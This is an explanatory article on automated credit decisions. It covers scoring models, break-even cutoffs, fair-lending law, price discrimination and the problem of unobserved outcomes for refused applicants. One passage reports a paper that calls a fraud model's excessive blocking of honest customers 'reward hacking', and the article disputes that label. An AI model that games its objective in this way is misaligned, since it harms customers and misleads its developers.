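# Automated credit decisions with competing objectives: default risk, lost revenue, reputational harm and fair-lending rules

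## How an automated credit decision is made

In an automated credit decision, a statistical model and a set of fixed rules do most of what a loan officer once did to approve, refuse or price a loan. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, dates the first rapid growth of such systems to the 1970s and 1980s, when lenders valued their speed and consistency. A lender wants the system to limit losses from default without turning away people who would have repaid, to comply with discrimination law, and to avoid damaging the lender's reputation. These aims sometimes conflict, and because a computer needs numbers, someone has to decide in advance how much of one aim to give up for another.

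### From application to score

Suppose someone who earns 4,000 a month and once paid a bill more than 30 days late applies online for a personal loan. The lender first collects data, mostly from a credit bureau, a company that gathers payment records from many lenders. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large US banks, the data usually cover the applicant's record of paying on time, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts, and the number of recent applications and new accounts. Some lenders add income and spending data from the applicant's bank account, which helps them assess people with little bureau data. In 2020, about one US adult in eight had too little bureau data for the most common scoring models to produce a score.

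A scoring model then reduces the data to a single number. Traditionally, this model is a scorecard, a table of points. The example in Poretschkin and Naeven's *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) has two entries, monthly income and the number of payments 30 to 59 days late. The applicant above gets −3 points for income and −13 for the one late payment. Having no such late payments would have given +8, so the late payment lowers the score by 21 points, while the lowest and highest income bands differ by only 9.

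The points come from past loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the procedure in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter written in 2007 for its examiners' credit card manual. The developer takes a sample of old accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, looks for the characteristics that separate them, and uses a statistical method to set the points. The sample normally also includes about 750 rejected applicants, and the developer has to guess how they would have behaved as borrowers. The method is often logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but Poretschkin and Naeven report that practitioners and regulators remain unsure whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

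Machine-learning models search for patterns that a developer would otherwise have to build in by hand. XGBoost, a widely used method, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In an example from FinRegLab, people who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer borrowers than those who use almost none or nearly all of it. A tree can capture this pattern, which a single weight on credit utilisation cannot. The resulting models are much larger than logistic regressions. Zhao and Cochran's logistic regressions typically selected 10 to 20 of the 1,976 features available from bank accounts, while their XGBoost models contained between 456 and 8,539 trees.

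Lenders commonly compare models by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On US accounts that consumers opened in 2018 and 2019, Zhao and Cochran obtained an AUC of 0.865 with logistic regression and 0.883 with XGBoost, using bureau data alone. Although the AUCs are close, a lender in their simulation that refused everyone above a 3% default risk could approve 67.7% of applicants with XGBoost, compared with 65.2% with logistic regression.

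### From score to probability

Besides a ranking, the lender needs a probability of default, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. To estimate it, the lender must first define default. Zhao and Cochran counted an account as defaulted if, within 12 months of opening, it fell at least 90 days behind, the lender wrote it off or seized the collateral, or the borrower included it in a bankruptcy. FICO scores, the best-known US bureau scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over 24 months. The same borrower has a higher probability of default over two years than over one, so a probability limit that suits one definition does not suit the other.

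The lender needs calibrated risk estimates, meaning that about 10% of the applicants given a 10% risk should default. A good AUC does not show this, because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants. Halving every estimate would leave the AUC unchanged, but the lender would then approve many people it meant to refuse. Because defaulters are rare, developers often give them extra weight in training, which helps the model learn to recognize them but tends to make its risk estimates too high.

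The auto-loan model in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) placed 3,561 defaulters in the tenth of borrowers it ranked as riskiest, compared with 3,065 for the bank's own model. But because it gives defaulters extra weight, its outputs are not default probabilities, and a lender can use them only to rank applicants. The XGBoost model in the credit-risk system described in *CredWise* (2026) also gives defaulters extra weight, but a second step fits a correction curve that converts the raw output into a calibrated probability. The system then compares that probability with its limit of 23%.

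### Rules, cutoff and price

The bank may also use checks outside the model. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter from the 2007 manual, describes several fraud checks a bank may use, such as verifying the name and address, looking for duplicate applications and confirming the Social Security number. The bank may also apply policy rules on top of the score, such as counting a past bankruptcy against the applicant separately. The text is old, but the FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* module still directs examiners to the manual as their primary reference for card banks.

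If an applicant passes these checks, the lender compares their estimated probability of default with a cutoff, the highest probability at which it still approves. Many lenders express the cutoff as a minimum score instead, since on most scales a higher score means a lower risk. In an illustration from FinRegLab, the lender approves automatically at 700 or above, refuses automatically below 600, and looks further at everyone in between. Staff may review those middle cases and may also override the system's recommendation. Bankers call it a low-side override when they approve someone who failed the cutoff, and a high-side override when they refuse someone who passed. Testing the scoring model alone therefore doesn't fully show who ends up with a loan.

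The lender can also adjust the terms of credit to the borrower's risk. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a mortgage borrower with a score of 760 pays 6% interest, while one with a score of 660 pays 6.7%. In another, a card customer with a high score gets a $10,000 limit, while one with a lower score gets $1,000.

A refused applicant in the United States receives an adverse action notice, which states the reasons for the refusal. An approved applicant's record of made and missed payments becomes training data for the next model. Banks retrain their models in batches, so the model in use stays fixed until its developers release an update, which gives the bank time to test the new version. According to FinRegLab, banks do not widely use continuously learning models or generative AI for underwriting, because of concerns that they cannot manage the risks effectively.

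### The break-even rule

The simplest way to choose a cutoff is to compare what a loan can earn with what it can lose. Let C be the profit on a repaid loan, L the loss on a default and p the probability of default. The expected profit is

(1 − p) × C − p × L.

This is positive when p × (C + L) is less than C, so the lender should approve when

p < C / (C + L).

If a repaid loan earns a profit of C = 100 and a default loses L = 500, the cutoff is a default risk of 100/600, or 16.7%. At that risk, five out of six loans are repaid, and their combined profit of 500 equals the loss on the sixth.

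The size of L depends on the loss given default, which *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) defines as the fraction of the customer's debt lost in a default. If a borrower defaults on 1,000 and the lender recovers half, the lender loses 500. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) uses figures chosen after discussions with a Romanian bank. Per unit lent, the lender earns 0.34 on a repaid loan, after an allowance for early repayment, and loses 0.9 on a default. The break-even probability of default is then 0.34/1.24, or about 27%.

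The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a lender's cutoff how it weighs defaults against repaid loans. If profit were the lender's only concern, a cutoff of p would mean that it considers the loss from a default to be (1 − p)/p times the profit from a repaid loan. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses a 10% threshold as an example, which corresponds to a ratio of 9. Zhao and Cochran simulated cutoffs of 3% for mainstream lenders, 5% for lenders with slightly riskier customers and 7% for subprime lenders, which correspond to ratios of about 32, 19 and 13. These ratios are only rough, since the cutoffs express an appetite for risk and the probabilities cover only the first year of the loan.

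### An example with two groups

An invented example illustrates the rule. A lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The groups differ in a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law restricts lenders from basing decisions on. The model does not use this characteristic. Each loan earns 100 if the borrower repays and loses 500 if the borrower defaults. The scores are accurate for both groups, so applicants with a 5% score have a 5% chance of default, but the lender cannot tell which of them will default.

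| Probability of default | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision at a 16.7% cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 70 | 60 | 30 | Approve |
| 15% | 10 | 20 | 30 | Approve |
| 25% | −50 | 20 | 40 | Refuse |

The lender approves 80 people in group A and 60 in group B. It expects to earn 4,400 from group A and 2,400 from group B, for a total of 6,800. It would expect to earn 6,300 if it approved only the safest applicants and 3,800 if it approved everyone.

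Approving everyone would still be profitable overall, with an average default rate of 13.5%, well below the cutoff. But the 60 riskiest loans would lose 3,000 in total. The cutoff applies to the riskiest applicant the lender approves, because the portfolio average can hide a loss on the riskiest loans. Under the break-even rule, the expected default rate among the 140 approved applicants is 8.6%. The FDIC manual similarly describes the choice as a comparison between the extra revenue from a higher approval rate and the cost of the extra bad accounts.

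If a default cost 600 instead of 500, the cutoff would fall to 14.3%, and loans at 15% risk would lose an average of 5 each. Approvals would drop from 80 to 60 in group A and from 60 to 30 in group B. A fairly modest error in the estimated loss could therefore halve the number of loans in one group, even if the estimates of default risk were perfect.

The rule also assumes that C and L are the same for every borrower. Zhao and Cochran note that this is often untrue. A card company that earns its money from people who carry a balance may find some riskier customers more profitable than safer ones. The rule does not account for a shortage of funds either. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* instead assumes that a lender which refuses one applicant lends the money to another of average risk. In the example, a randomly chosen applicant is worth an expected 19, so a lender short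 of funds would do better to lend to one of those than to an applicant with a 15% risk, who is worth an expected 10.

Even where these assumptions hold, the formula covers only the money the lender expects to gain or lose on each loan, based on its estimated probabilities. Those estimates can be wrong, and when a model overstates the risk of someone who would have repaid, the lender loses revenue that never appears in its accounts. The formula omits what customers, investors or the press may think of a lender that approves 80 people in one group and 60 in another. It also leaves out discrimination law, which may forbid a way of choosing borrowers even if it is profitable.

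## Whether profit can stand for everything a lender must weigh

A lender can account for what the break-even rule leaves out by keeping profit as the sole aim and extending the calculation. If bad publicity drives customers away, the lender can subtract the lost business. If a regulator may fine it, the lender can subtract the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay. The system would then need no separate rules about fairness or reputation, because it would seek the highest long-run profit.

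The argument has three premises:

1. Every harm that matters eventually reaches the lender's accounts, as a bad loan, a lost customer or a fine.
2. The lender can estimate the size of each of these costs.
3. A legal duty matters only through the penalty the lender expects for breaking it.

Having profit as the only aim is appealing partly because nobody has to decide how much profit to give up for a smaller difference between two groups' approval rates. There is also an old argument that pursuing profit itself works against discrimination.

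### Becker's argument

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that people who act on a prejudice lose money by doing so. If the lender in the invented example dislikes group B and refuses all its members, it gives up 2,400 of its expected profit of 6,800. If it refuses only the group B applicants with a 15% risk, it gives up 300. A rival without the prejudice could make those loans and earn that profit, so in a competitive market the prejudiced lender should lose business.

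Becker's reasoning also provides a test for bias. An unbiased lender requires the same minimum expected profit from applicants in every group. If borrowers who barely qualify earn the lender more in one group than in another, it has held the first group to a higher standard. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to interest rates in an audit of a US online lending platform. If competing lenders price risk accurately, loans to each group should be about equally profitable.

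For approvals, the test has to compare borrowers near the cutoff, because averages can mislead. The lender in the example applies one cutoff to everyone, and the riskiest borrowers it accepts are worth 10 each in both groups. But it earns an average of 55 per loan in group A and 40 in group B, because more of the approved applicants in group B have a 15% risk. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the lender favours group B.

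A US national commission concluded in 1972 that cultural change and market forces would largely end discrimination in consumer credit, according to *The CFPB and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a history from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act two years later, so nobody can know whether the commission was right. Studies since then mostly find smaller disparities where lenders face more competition, but they have not separated bias from other causes.

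Even if Becker is right, his argument protects only applicants who would be profitable to accept, not the 40 people in group B with a 25% risk, most of whom would repay. It also depends on lenders pursuing long-run profit, which is difficult when they must judge staff and models on results that arrive sooner.

### A lender that rewarded the wrong measure

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British company that made small, unsecured loans, averaging about £290 at an annual rate of about 660%. Most of its profit depended on customers who topped up their loans over the next year or two. But the company paid its loan examiners a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted within the first few months. Rewarding them for long-run profit was probably impractical, since staff turnover was 62% over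 six months.

The company's branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, although immigrants saw only examiners from the same background. Examiners could approve or refuse a loan but could not change its amount or interest rate. Some were stricter than others, so chance decided whether a borderline applicant got a loan. Dobbie and colleagues used this variation to estimate the profit on borrowers near the cutoff, as Becker's test requires. The data covered 45,507 applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

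The company earned £197 from borderline native-born applicants and £570 more than that from borderline immigrant applicants. It earned £340 from borderline younger applicants and £348 more than that from borderline older ones. The study found no significant difference between women and men. Judged by the company's own profit, its examiners were too strict with immigrants and older people.

The bonus is a plausible explanation. Among applicants with the same predicted long-run profit, immigrants and older people were more likely to default early, perhaps because they had less cash to absorb a shock. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated Becker's test with early default in place of profit, they found no statistically significant bias, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out bias. Borderline older applicants, for example, were an estimated 14 percentage points less likely to default than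 younger ones.

The pattern of refusals is more convincing. The second most lenient fifth of examiners lent to 8.5 percentage points fewer of their applicants than the most lenient fifth did. The extra refusals cut the default rate by 2.3 points, while random refusals would have cut it by about 0.2. But they also lowered profit by £29 per applicant, which was worse than refusing people at random. A machine-learning model that refused the same number, starting with the least profitable, would have raised profit by £38 per applicant, or £33 without using nationality, age or sex.

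The study estimates that choosing applicants by predicted long-run profit would have raised profit by 21% per applicant, and by 61% among borderline cases. These figures assume that the model correctly predicts the profit from people who never took out a loan. The model showed no sign of bias by nationality, age or sex.

These findings support using long-run profit rather than a short-term substitute. They also weaken Becker's claim that competition will remove bias. If examiners change jobs quickly at every lender, competitors have the same reason to reward short-term results. In a tentative comparison, bias against immigrants was about as large in London, where the company had more competitors, as it was elsewhere.

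Developers face a similar problem when they choose what a model should optimise. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that institutions should review this choice as carefully as any other risk policy. Their example is a model that blocks transactions it flags as possible fraud. A missed fraud soon appears as a loss, while the cost of blocking honest customers is spread out, arrives late and is often left out of the objective. When it is left out, the model blocks too many people but still performs well on the measures its developers watch.

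The break-even rule shows how this could happen in lending. Suppose each borrower who repays brings the lender in the example another 100 in later business. The gain from a repaid loan is then 200, and the cutoff rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. The lender should then approve the 60 applicants with a 25% risk, 40 of whom are in group B. If it counts only the first loan, it will refuse all 60, even if it has no prejudice against group B.

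Aldridge and Krawciw call the fraud model's behaviour reward hacking, a term from AI safety for a system that finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. The label doesn't quite fit, because the model does what its developers told it to do, and they chose the wrong costs. The paper's numerical examples also use artificial data, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Correct costs don't necessarily produce equal results either. In the original example the costs are right, and the lender still refuses twice as many people in group B as in group A. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore propose a separate check for such disparities.

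### Harm that falls on someone else

Even a perfect forecast of profit leaves out harm that costs the lender nothing. If the lender in the example refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses 100, whether the applicant wanted the loan for a holiday or for a car to get to work. The applicant could lose far more in the second case.

Lending can also harm the borrowers who are approved. The British company earned more from borderline immigrants because they paid it more, at very high interest rates. That profit doesn't show whether the loans made them better off, and Dobbie and colleagues say the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown. Gillis's law review article *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* (2025) cites evidence from Britain that payday loans can cause people to default more and to exceed their overdraft limits. Some of the losses fall on the borrower's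 bank rather than on the payday lender.

Sometimes even the loss from a default falls on someone other than the lender. Many US mortgage lenders sell their loans, and the buyer usually takes on the risk that the borrower will not repay. Dobbie and colleagues cite research finding that such sales weakened lenders' incentive to screen subprime borrowers before the 2008 financial crisis.

Harm that a lender causes can reduce its profit through lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. But lawsuits and bad press depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the lender, and a refused applicant rarely knows how the lender treated similar people. Legislators could make lenders pay for harm that doesn't otherwise reduce their profit, but they would first have to decide which harms count and how much, and they can't work that out from the lender's profits.

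### Losses too rare to estimate

Lenders have plenty of data on defaults, but they may have no experience at all of a discrimination scandal or a major enforcement case.

A lender with a 1% chance of a scandal each year has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the yearly chance is 20%, it still has an 11% chance of doing so. Ten years without a scandal therefore can't rule out either figure. If a scandal would cost 50 million, the expected cost is 0.5 million a year at 1% and 10 million at 20%, and that difference could easily change which lending policy is most profitable.

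The lender could look at scandals elsewhere or ask experts, but it would still rely heavily on judgement. The alternatives need judgement too, since somebody has to choose the level of any fixed limit on unequal treatment, but such a limit is easier to check than a guess inside a profit forecast. The guess is also risky because an automated system that searches many policies for the most profitable tends to choose those whose hidden costs the lender has underestimated.

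### A prohibition is not a price

The third premise implies that a lender should break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose treating group B worse would raise profit by 300, and the lender estimates a 1% chance of a 20,000 fine. The expected penalty is 200, so a profit-maximising system would go ahead. If the regulator then halved its inspections, the expected penalty might fall to 100 and the practice would look even more profitable, although its effect on group B would be the same.

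Lenders do not have this choice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act makes it "unlawful" for a creditor to discriminate on the listed grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction, as quoted in *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, a manual of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A profit motive does not excuse disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Gillis explains that a lender using race to set prices is liable whether it acts out of hostility or for profit. Gillis adds that disparate treatment is hard to detect. If lenders considered only the expected penalties for breaking the law, they would have the least reason to obey it where violations were easiest to hide.

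One reply is to make the penalty for breaking the law infinite in the profit calculation. This rules out any practice that the lender knows to be illegal, but the law then works as a fixed limit, and calling it a price adds nothing. An infinite penalty also fails when the lender is unsure whether a practice is legal, because even a tiny chance of a violation would have an infinite expected cost and the lender could not lend at all.

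A better reply is that lenders should maximise profit within the law. Many defenders of profit would probably accept this, but accepting it means giving up the claim that profit alone is enough. It also leaves open what a lender should do when a practice is profitable but its legality is disputed.

### Charging more to people who shop around less

Besides adjusting prices to risk, lenders can charge more to people who are likely to accept a higher price, which economists call price discrimination. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% risk of default, and one of them never compares offers. If the lender raises that borrower's price so that a repaid loan earns 150 instead of 100, its expected profit rises from 70 to 117.5. The higher payments may make default more likely, but even if the borrower's risk more than doubled to 12%, the lender would still expect to earn 72, which is more than it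 expected at the original price.

In many markets, the people willing to pay most are well off, such as first-class airline passengers. Gillis argues that in consumer credit they are more often people who have little cash, know little about finance or rarely compare offers. One study that Gillis cites found a 0.54-percentage-point gap between the mortgage rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles for similar borrowers and loans, worth about $6,500 on a $250,000 loan. Another found that racial minorities paid rates 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points higher after accounting for the cost of credit risk. A third study disputes that minorities pay more overall, because differences in upfront charges offset their higher rates.

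Lenders may gain a lot by adjusting prices to predicted demand. Research on an online car-loan company estimated that doing so could raise expected revenue by 47%. Little is publicly known about how many lenders do this, but Gillis expects the practice to grow as they collect more data.

The competition in Becker's argument does little to protect these borrowers. A rival could offer them a lower price, but they overpay because they don't look at rivals' offers. If more of them belong to group B, the lender will earn more on group B loans than on equally risky group A loans. Under the profit test that Coots and colleagues use, this difference is a sign of discrimination, even though it results from the lender maximising profit.

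Price discrimination can also help some people, because a seller that charges some customers more may be able to serve others who could not afford a single price for everyone. In credit, however, the customers who pay more may be the poorer ones.

US courts have been reluctant to accept that the market justifies such differences. The best-known example is *Miller v. Countrywide*, as described by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The plaintiffs alleged that the mortgage lender Countrywide allowed subjective surcharges on top of a risk-based rate, and that Black applicants were more likely to pay higher rates and fees than similar white applicants. In 2008 the court rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" justified the differences. It was ruling on Countrywide's motion to dismiss, so it let the case proceed without deciding whether Countrywide had discriminated.

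The case concerned disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Coots and colleagues read the case law as accepting only creditworthiness as a justification, though they note that no court has yet applied that reading to algorithmic pricing. Gillis finds the law less clear, since some official guidance, including the FDIC's 2021 examination manual, lists "cost and profitability" among the relevant factors. The use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is also contested. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, defended it in comments urging the CFPB to withdraw a proposed rule (NCLC, 2025).

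Gillis proposes judging each pricing practice by the size of the disparity and the legitimacy of the strategy behind it. This would avoid the problems of two simpler rules. Disparate-impact law would mainly restrain practices that earn lenders nothing if profit were always a sufficient justification. If credit risk were the only accepted justification, any other pricing practice that left a protected group paying even slightly more would be illegal.

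## False declines and the revenue a lender never observes

A false decline is the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. In the invented example, the lender refuses the 60 applicants who have a 25% risk of default. Of these, 45 would repay and 15 would default, so three-quarters of the refusals are false declines. Each false decline costs the lender the 100 it would have earned, for a total of 4,500. This revenue is counterfactual because the lender would have earned it only by approving those applicants.

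The other 15 refusals are correct and save the lender 7,500. Because the lender cannot tell the 15 from the 45, it still does better to refuse all 60. The 4,500 is what a perfect model could recover, not an estimate of what the lender would gain by approving more people with its current model.

Some false declines are avoidable because they happen when the model overestimates risk. Suppose it assigns a 20% risk to the 30 applicants in group B whose true risk is 15%. The lender refuses them and loses an expected profit of 300. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, use the term "inefficient rejections" for cases where a lender refuses people whose true risk would have justified a loan.

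Lenders also earn no revenue from approved applicants who borrow elsewhere, but these are not false declines. Lenders can track them with the offer acceptance rate, which Coots and colleagues define as the share of approved applicants who accept the lender's offer. A low acceptance rate suggests a problem with the price or terms, which a higher cutoff would not fix.

In the payments business, a false decline can also mean a fraud filter blocking a genuine card payment, where the costs differ from those in lending. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which blocking a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while blocking a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore block a $100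 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Most of the large payments it blocks could well be genuine. A cardholder can usually confirm that a payment was genuine, so the bank finds out about its mistake, whereas a refused loan applicant cannot prove that they would have repaid.

### Why errors about refused applicants persist

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. The resulting gap in the data is known as selective labels, and it feeds on itself:

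1. The lender trains a model on people it approved in the past.
2. The model scores new applicants, and the lender refuses those above the cutoff.
3. Over the following months, the lender sees which approved applicants repay. It learns nothing about the others.
4. It adds the new records to its data, trains the next model and returns to step 2.

Retraining a credit model on the lender's own loans corrects underestimates of risk much better than overestimates. If the model estimates a 10% default risk for people whose true risk is 25%, the lender approves them and records more defaults than predicted, and the next model raises its estimate. If the model estimates 25% for people whose true risk is 10%, the lender refuses them and never sees them repay. Later models also have few records from which to estimate the risk of a group that lenders often refused in the past. Blattner and Nelson call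 this "credit score hysteresis", meaning that unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit records later.

Selective labels can also make a model too lenient. Approved borrowers are safer than applicants in general, so a model that has seen only them may be too optimistic about everyone else. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the people it approved. A check on past borrowers suggested that about 1% of the people the model approved would default, but the figure was 21% among new applicants. Ordinary measures may give little warning of the problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy falls only slightly as models train on this kind of data.

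How much the missing records matter depends partly on how the lender chose whom to refuse. If it used only data that the model also uses, then approved and refused applicants with the same data should default at the same rate. Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random, even though the refusals themselves are not random. If staff also refused people because of something outside the model's data, such as a court judgment, the refused applicants will be riskier than approved ones with the same data. A lender can rarely tell from its own data which case applies. If it applied a strict cutoff, it may have no approved applicants who resemble the refused ones.

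A model's agreement with past credit decisions is not evidence that those decisions were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, trained a scorecard on approved applicants and then scored 264 refused ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the study concluded that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. That may be true, but the study had no repayment outcomes for the refused applicants, so it could not have identified any false declines.

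### Upper and lower bounds

A lender that wants to assume nothing about refused applicants can calculate the default rate twice, once as if all of them would have repaid and once as if none would have. The true rate must lie between the two results.

In the example, the lender expects six defaults among its approved applicants in each group. If everyone it refused would have repaid, the default rate for all applicants would be 6% in both groups. If all of them would have defaulted, the rate would be 26% in group A and 46% in group B. The true rates are 11% and 16%. The range is twice as wide for group B because the lender refused twice as many of its members.

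With real data, the range can be very wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender that issued 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications in 2012. Of the borrowers, 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. Based on these counts alone, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%, and the number of false declines anywhere from zero to 337,277. These bounds are safe but too wide to use for setting a cutoff.

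Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined whether a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications could still tell which characteristics raise the risk of default and which lower it. Bücker narrowed the range of possible estimates by assuming only that, among existing customers with the same recorded data, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as those who would default. Of nine scorecard weights that were statistically significant among approved customers, five kept the same sign throughout the estimated range. After allowing for sampling error, only the weight for the lowest credit-bureau class did. The limit of 1.65 is a judgement that the bank's data cannot confirm.

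### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct solution is to approve some applicants regardless of their score and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that did this, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. It approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. It counted a loan as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. In the random sample, 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% among the 39,579 applicants it had approved in the usual way.

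These figures allow a rough estimate of Monedo's false declines. The company had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those loans went bad, 73% to 84% of loans to the applicants it refused would have had to go bad for the overall rate to reach 66%. About one in six to one in four refusals would then have been false declines. The estimate assumes that the random sample and the usual approvals came from similar applicants, and it is of little use for lenders with safer customers.

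Random approval needs few assumptions. The lender must choose applicants by chance, and conditions must not change so much that the results become outdated. The main drawback is the cost, because the lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out. In the example, each loan to an applicant with a 25% risk loses an average of 50. A larger lender with the same costs would expect to lose 5,000 on 100 such loans. If 25 of the borrowers defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk would run from about 16.5% to 33.5%, so the lender still could not quite rule out that these loans break even. Borrowers suffer too, since two-thirds of those in Monedo's random sample fell seriously behind.

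A lender needs fewer loans if it only wants to know whether it has a problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested this approach with two machine-learning methods on three credit data sets. Approving 2% to 5% of the refused applicants was enough to show how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Approving some of them improved the quality of the lender's refusals, but accuracy was highest when it approved none, so a lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would stop it.

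Some applicants who would usually be refused get loans by chance rather than through a deliberate experiment, as happened at the British company whose loan examiners differed in strictness. US regulators periodically examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in their local communities. Blattner and Nelson found that banks lend more just before an examination, and they used the extra loans to estimate the risk of borderline applicants. This method works only if the timing of the examination is unrelated to the quality of the applicants, and it reveals little about people far above the cutoff, whom the bank always refuses.

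### Guessing the missing outcomes

Most lenders have no random sample, but they can use reject inference, a family of methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. One example is the FDIC's old procedure of adding about 750 rejected applicants to the development sample. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several such methods and tested them on Monedo's random sample.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Assumption | How it can fail | AUC |
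|---|---|---|---:|
| Leave them out | Approved borrowers provide enough information | The model sees too few risky applicants | 0.798 |
| Label them all as defaulters | Every refusal was correct | Every false decline becomes a false default | 0.668 |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | The bureau score separates good risks from bad | The model copies the bureau's errors | 0.798 |
| Label them with the lender's own model | The model is right about people unlike its borrowers | The model learns from its own errors | 0.803 |
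| Parcelling: label them by score band, at a higher default rate | The lender knows how much riskier they are | The lender guesses the wrong rate | 0.804 |
| Reweighting: give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | Similar borrowers can stand in for them | Some have no similar borrowers | 0.804 |
| Heckman model: estimate approval and default together | The model captures unrecorded reasons for refusal | Results are poor when approval closely tracks default risk | 0.803 |
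| Self-learning: label only selected applicants | The labels are reliable for those selected | Wrong labels spread through later rounds | 0.817 |

Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter was by far the most harmful method. It treats past refusals as evidence against similar applicants, even though nobody saw the refused applicants default. Most of the other methods were barely better than leaving refused applicants out.

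The best result came from the team's own method. It discards the refused applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because the model has the least relevant data on them, and those most similar to approved borrowers, because they add little. A simple model then labels the cases it predicts most confidently, and the team trains XGBoost on the enlarged data. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also select which refused applicants to label, because they consider it unsafe to extrapolate blindly from approved borrowers to everyone else.

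For an average loan of $375, and assuming that the lender loses half of the debt in a default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their training method adds $2.97 of profit per loan. The estimated gain was much larger, $29.27 per loan, when the lender used refused applicants to check the model and chose its approval rate from the results. The check treats each refused applicant's old score as a probability of default, draws an outcome at random, measures the model's performance, and averages the results over many repetitions. The old scores are imperfect, but in simulations even poor ones gave a better forecast than ignoring refused applicants. The results come from one unusually risky market, and the team tested its own methods. Still, the random sample makes the evidence better than most in this field.

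Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worthwhile. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others think the methods bring moderate improvements. One difficulty is that a lender's own data may not settle the matter. To correct for unrecorded reasons behind refusals, statisticians look for a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts default but did not affect approval. Bücker argues that a good scorecard leaves no such variable, because it will use any characteristic that helps to predict default, and that characteristic will then affect approval.

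The German bank illustrates this. A 2013 analysis, which Bücker co-authored, used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable. This had almost no effect on approval, but it hardly predicted default either. Only the credit-bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and the bank had relied on it when approving people. The data therefore gave almost no information about how selective the bank had been. The odds of approval for someone who would repay could have been 1.6 times those for someone who would default, or more than 600,000 times. Bücker's argument has exceptions. A characteristic may matter in a way that the scorecard could not represent. For example, risk may be high at both extremes of the characteristic when the scorecard allows only a straight line.

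### Records with other lenders and thin files

A refused applicant may still have a car loan or a credit card, and credit bureau records can show whether they repaid it. Blattner and Nelson used such records, covering 50 million people between 2009 and 2017, to study US mortgage applicants. They checked whether an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying for the mortgage. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product.

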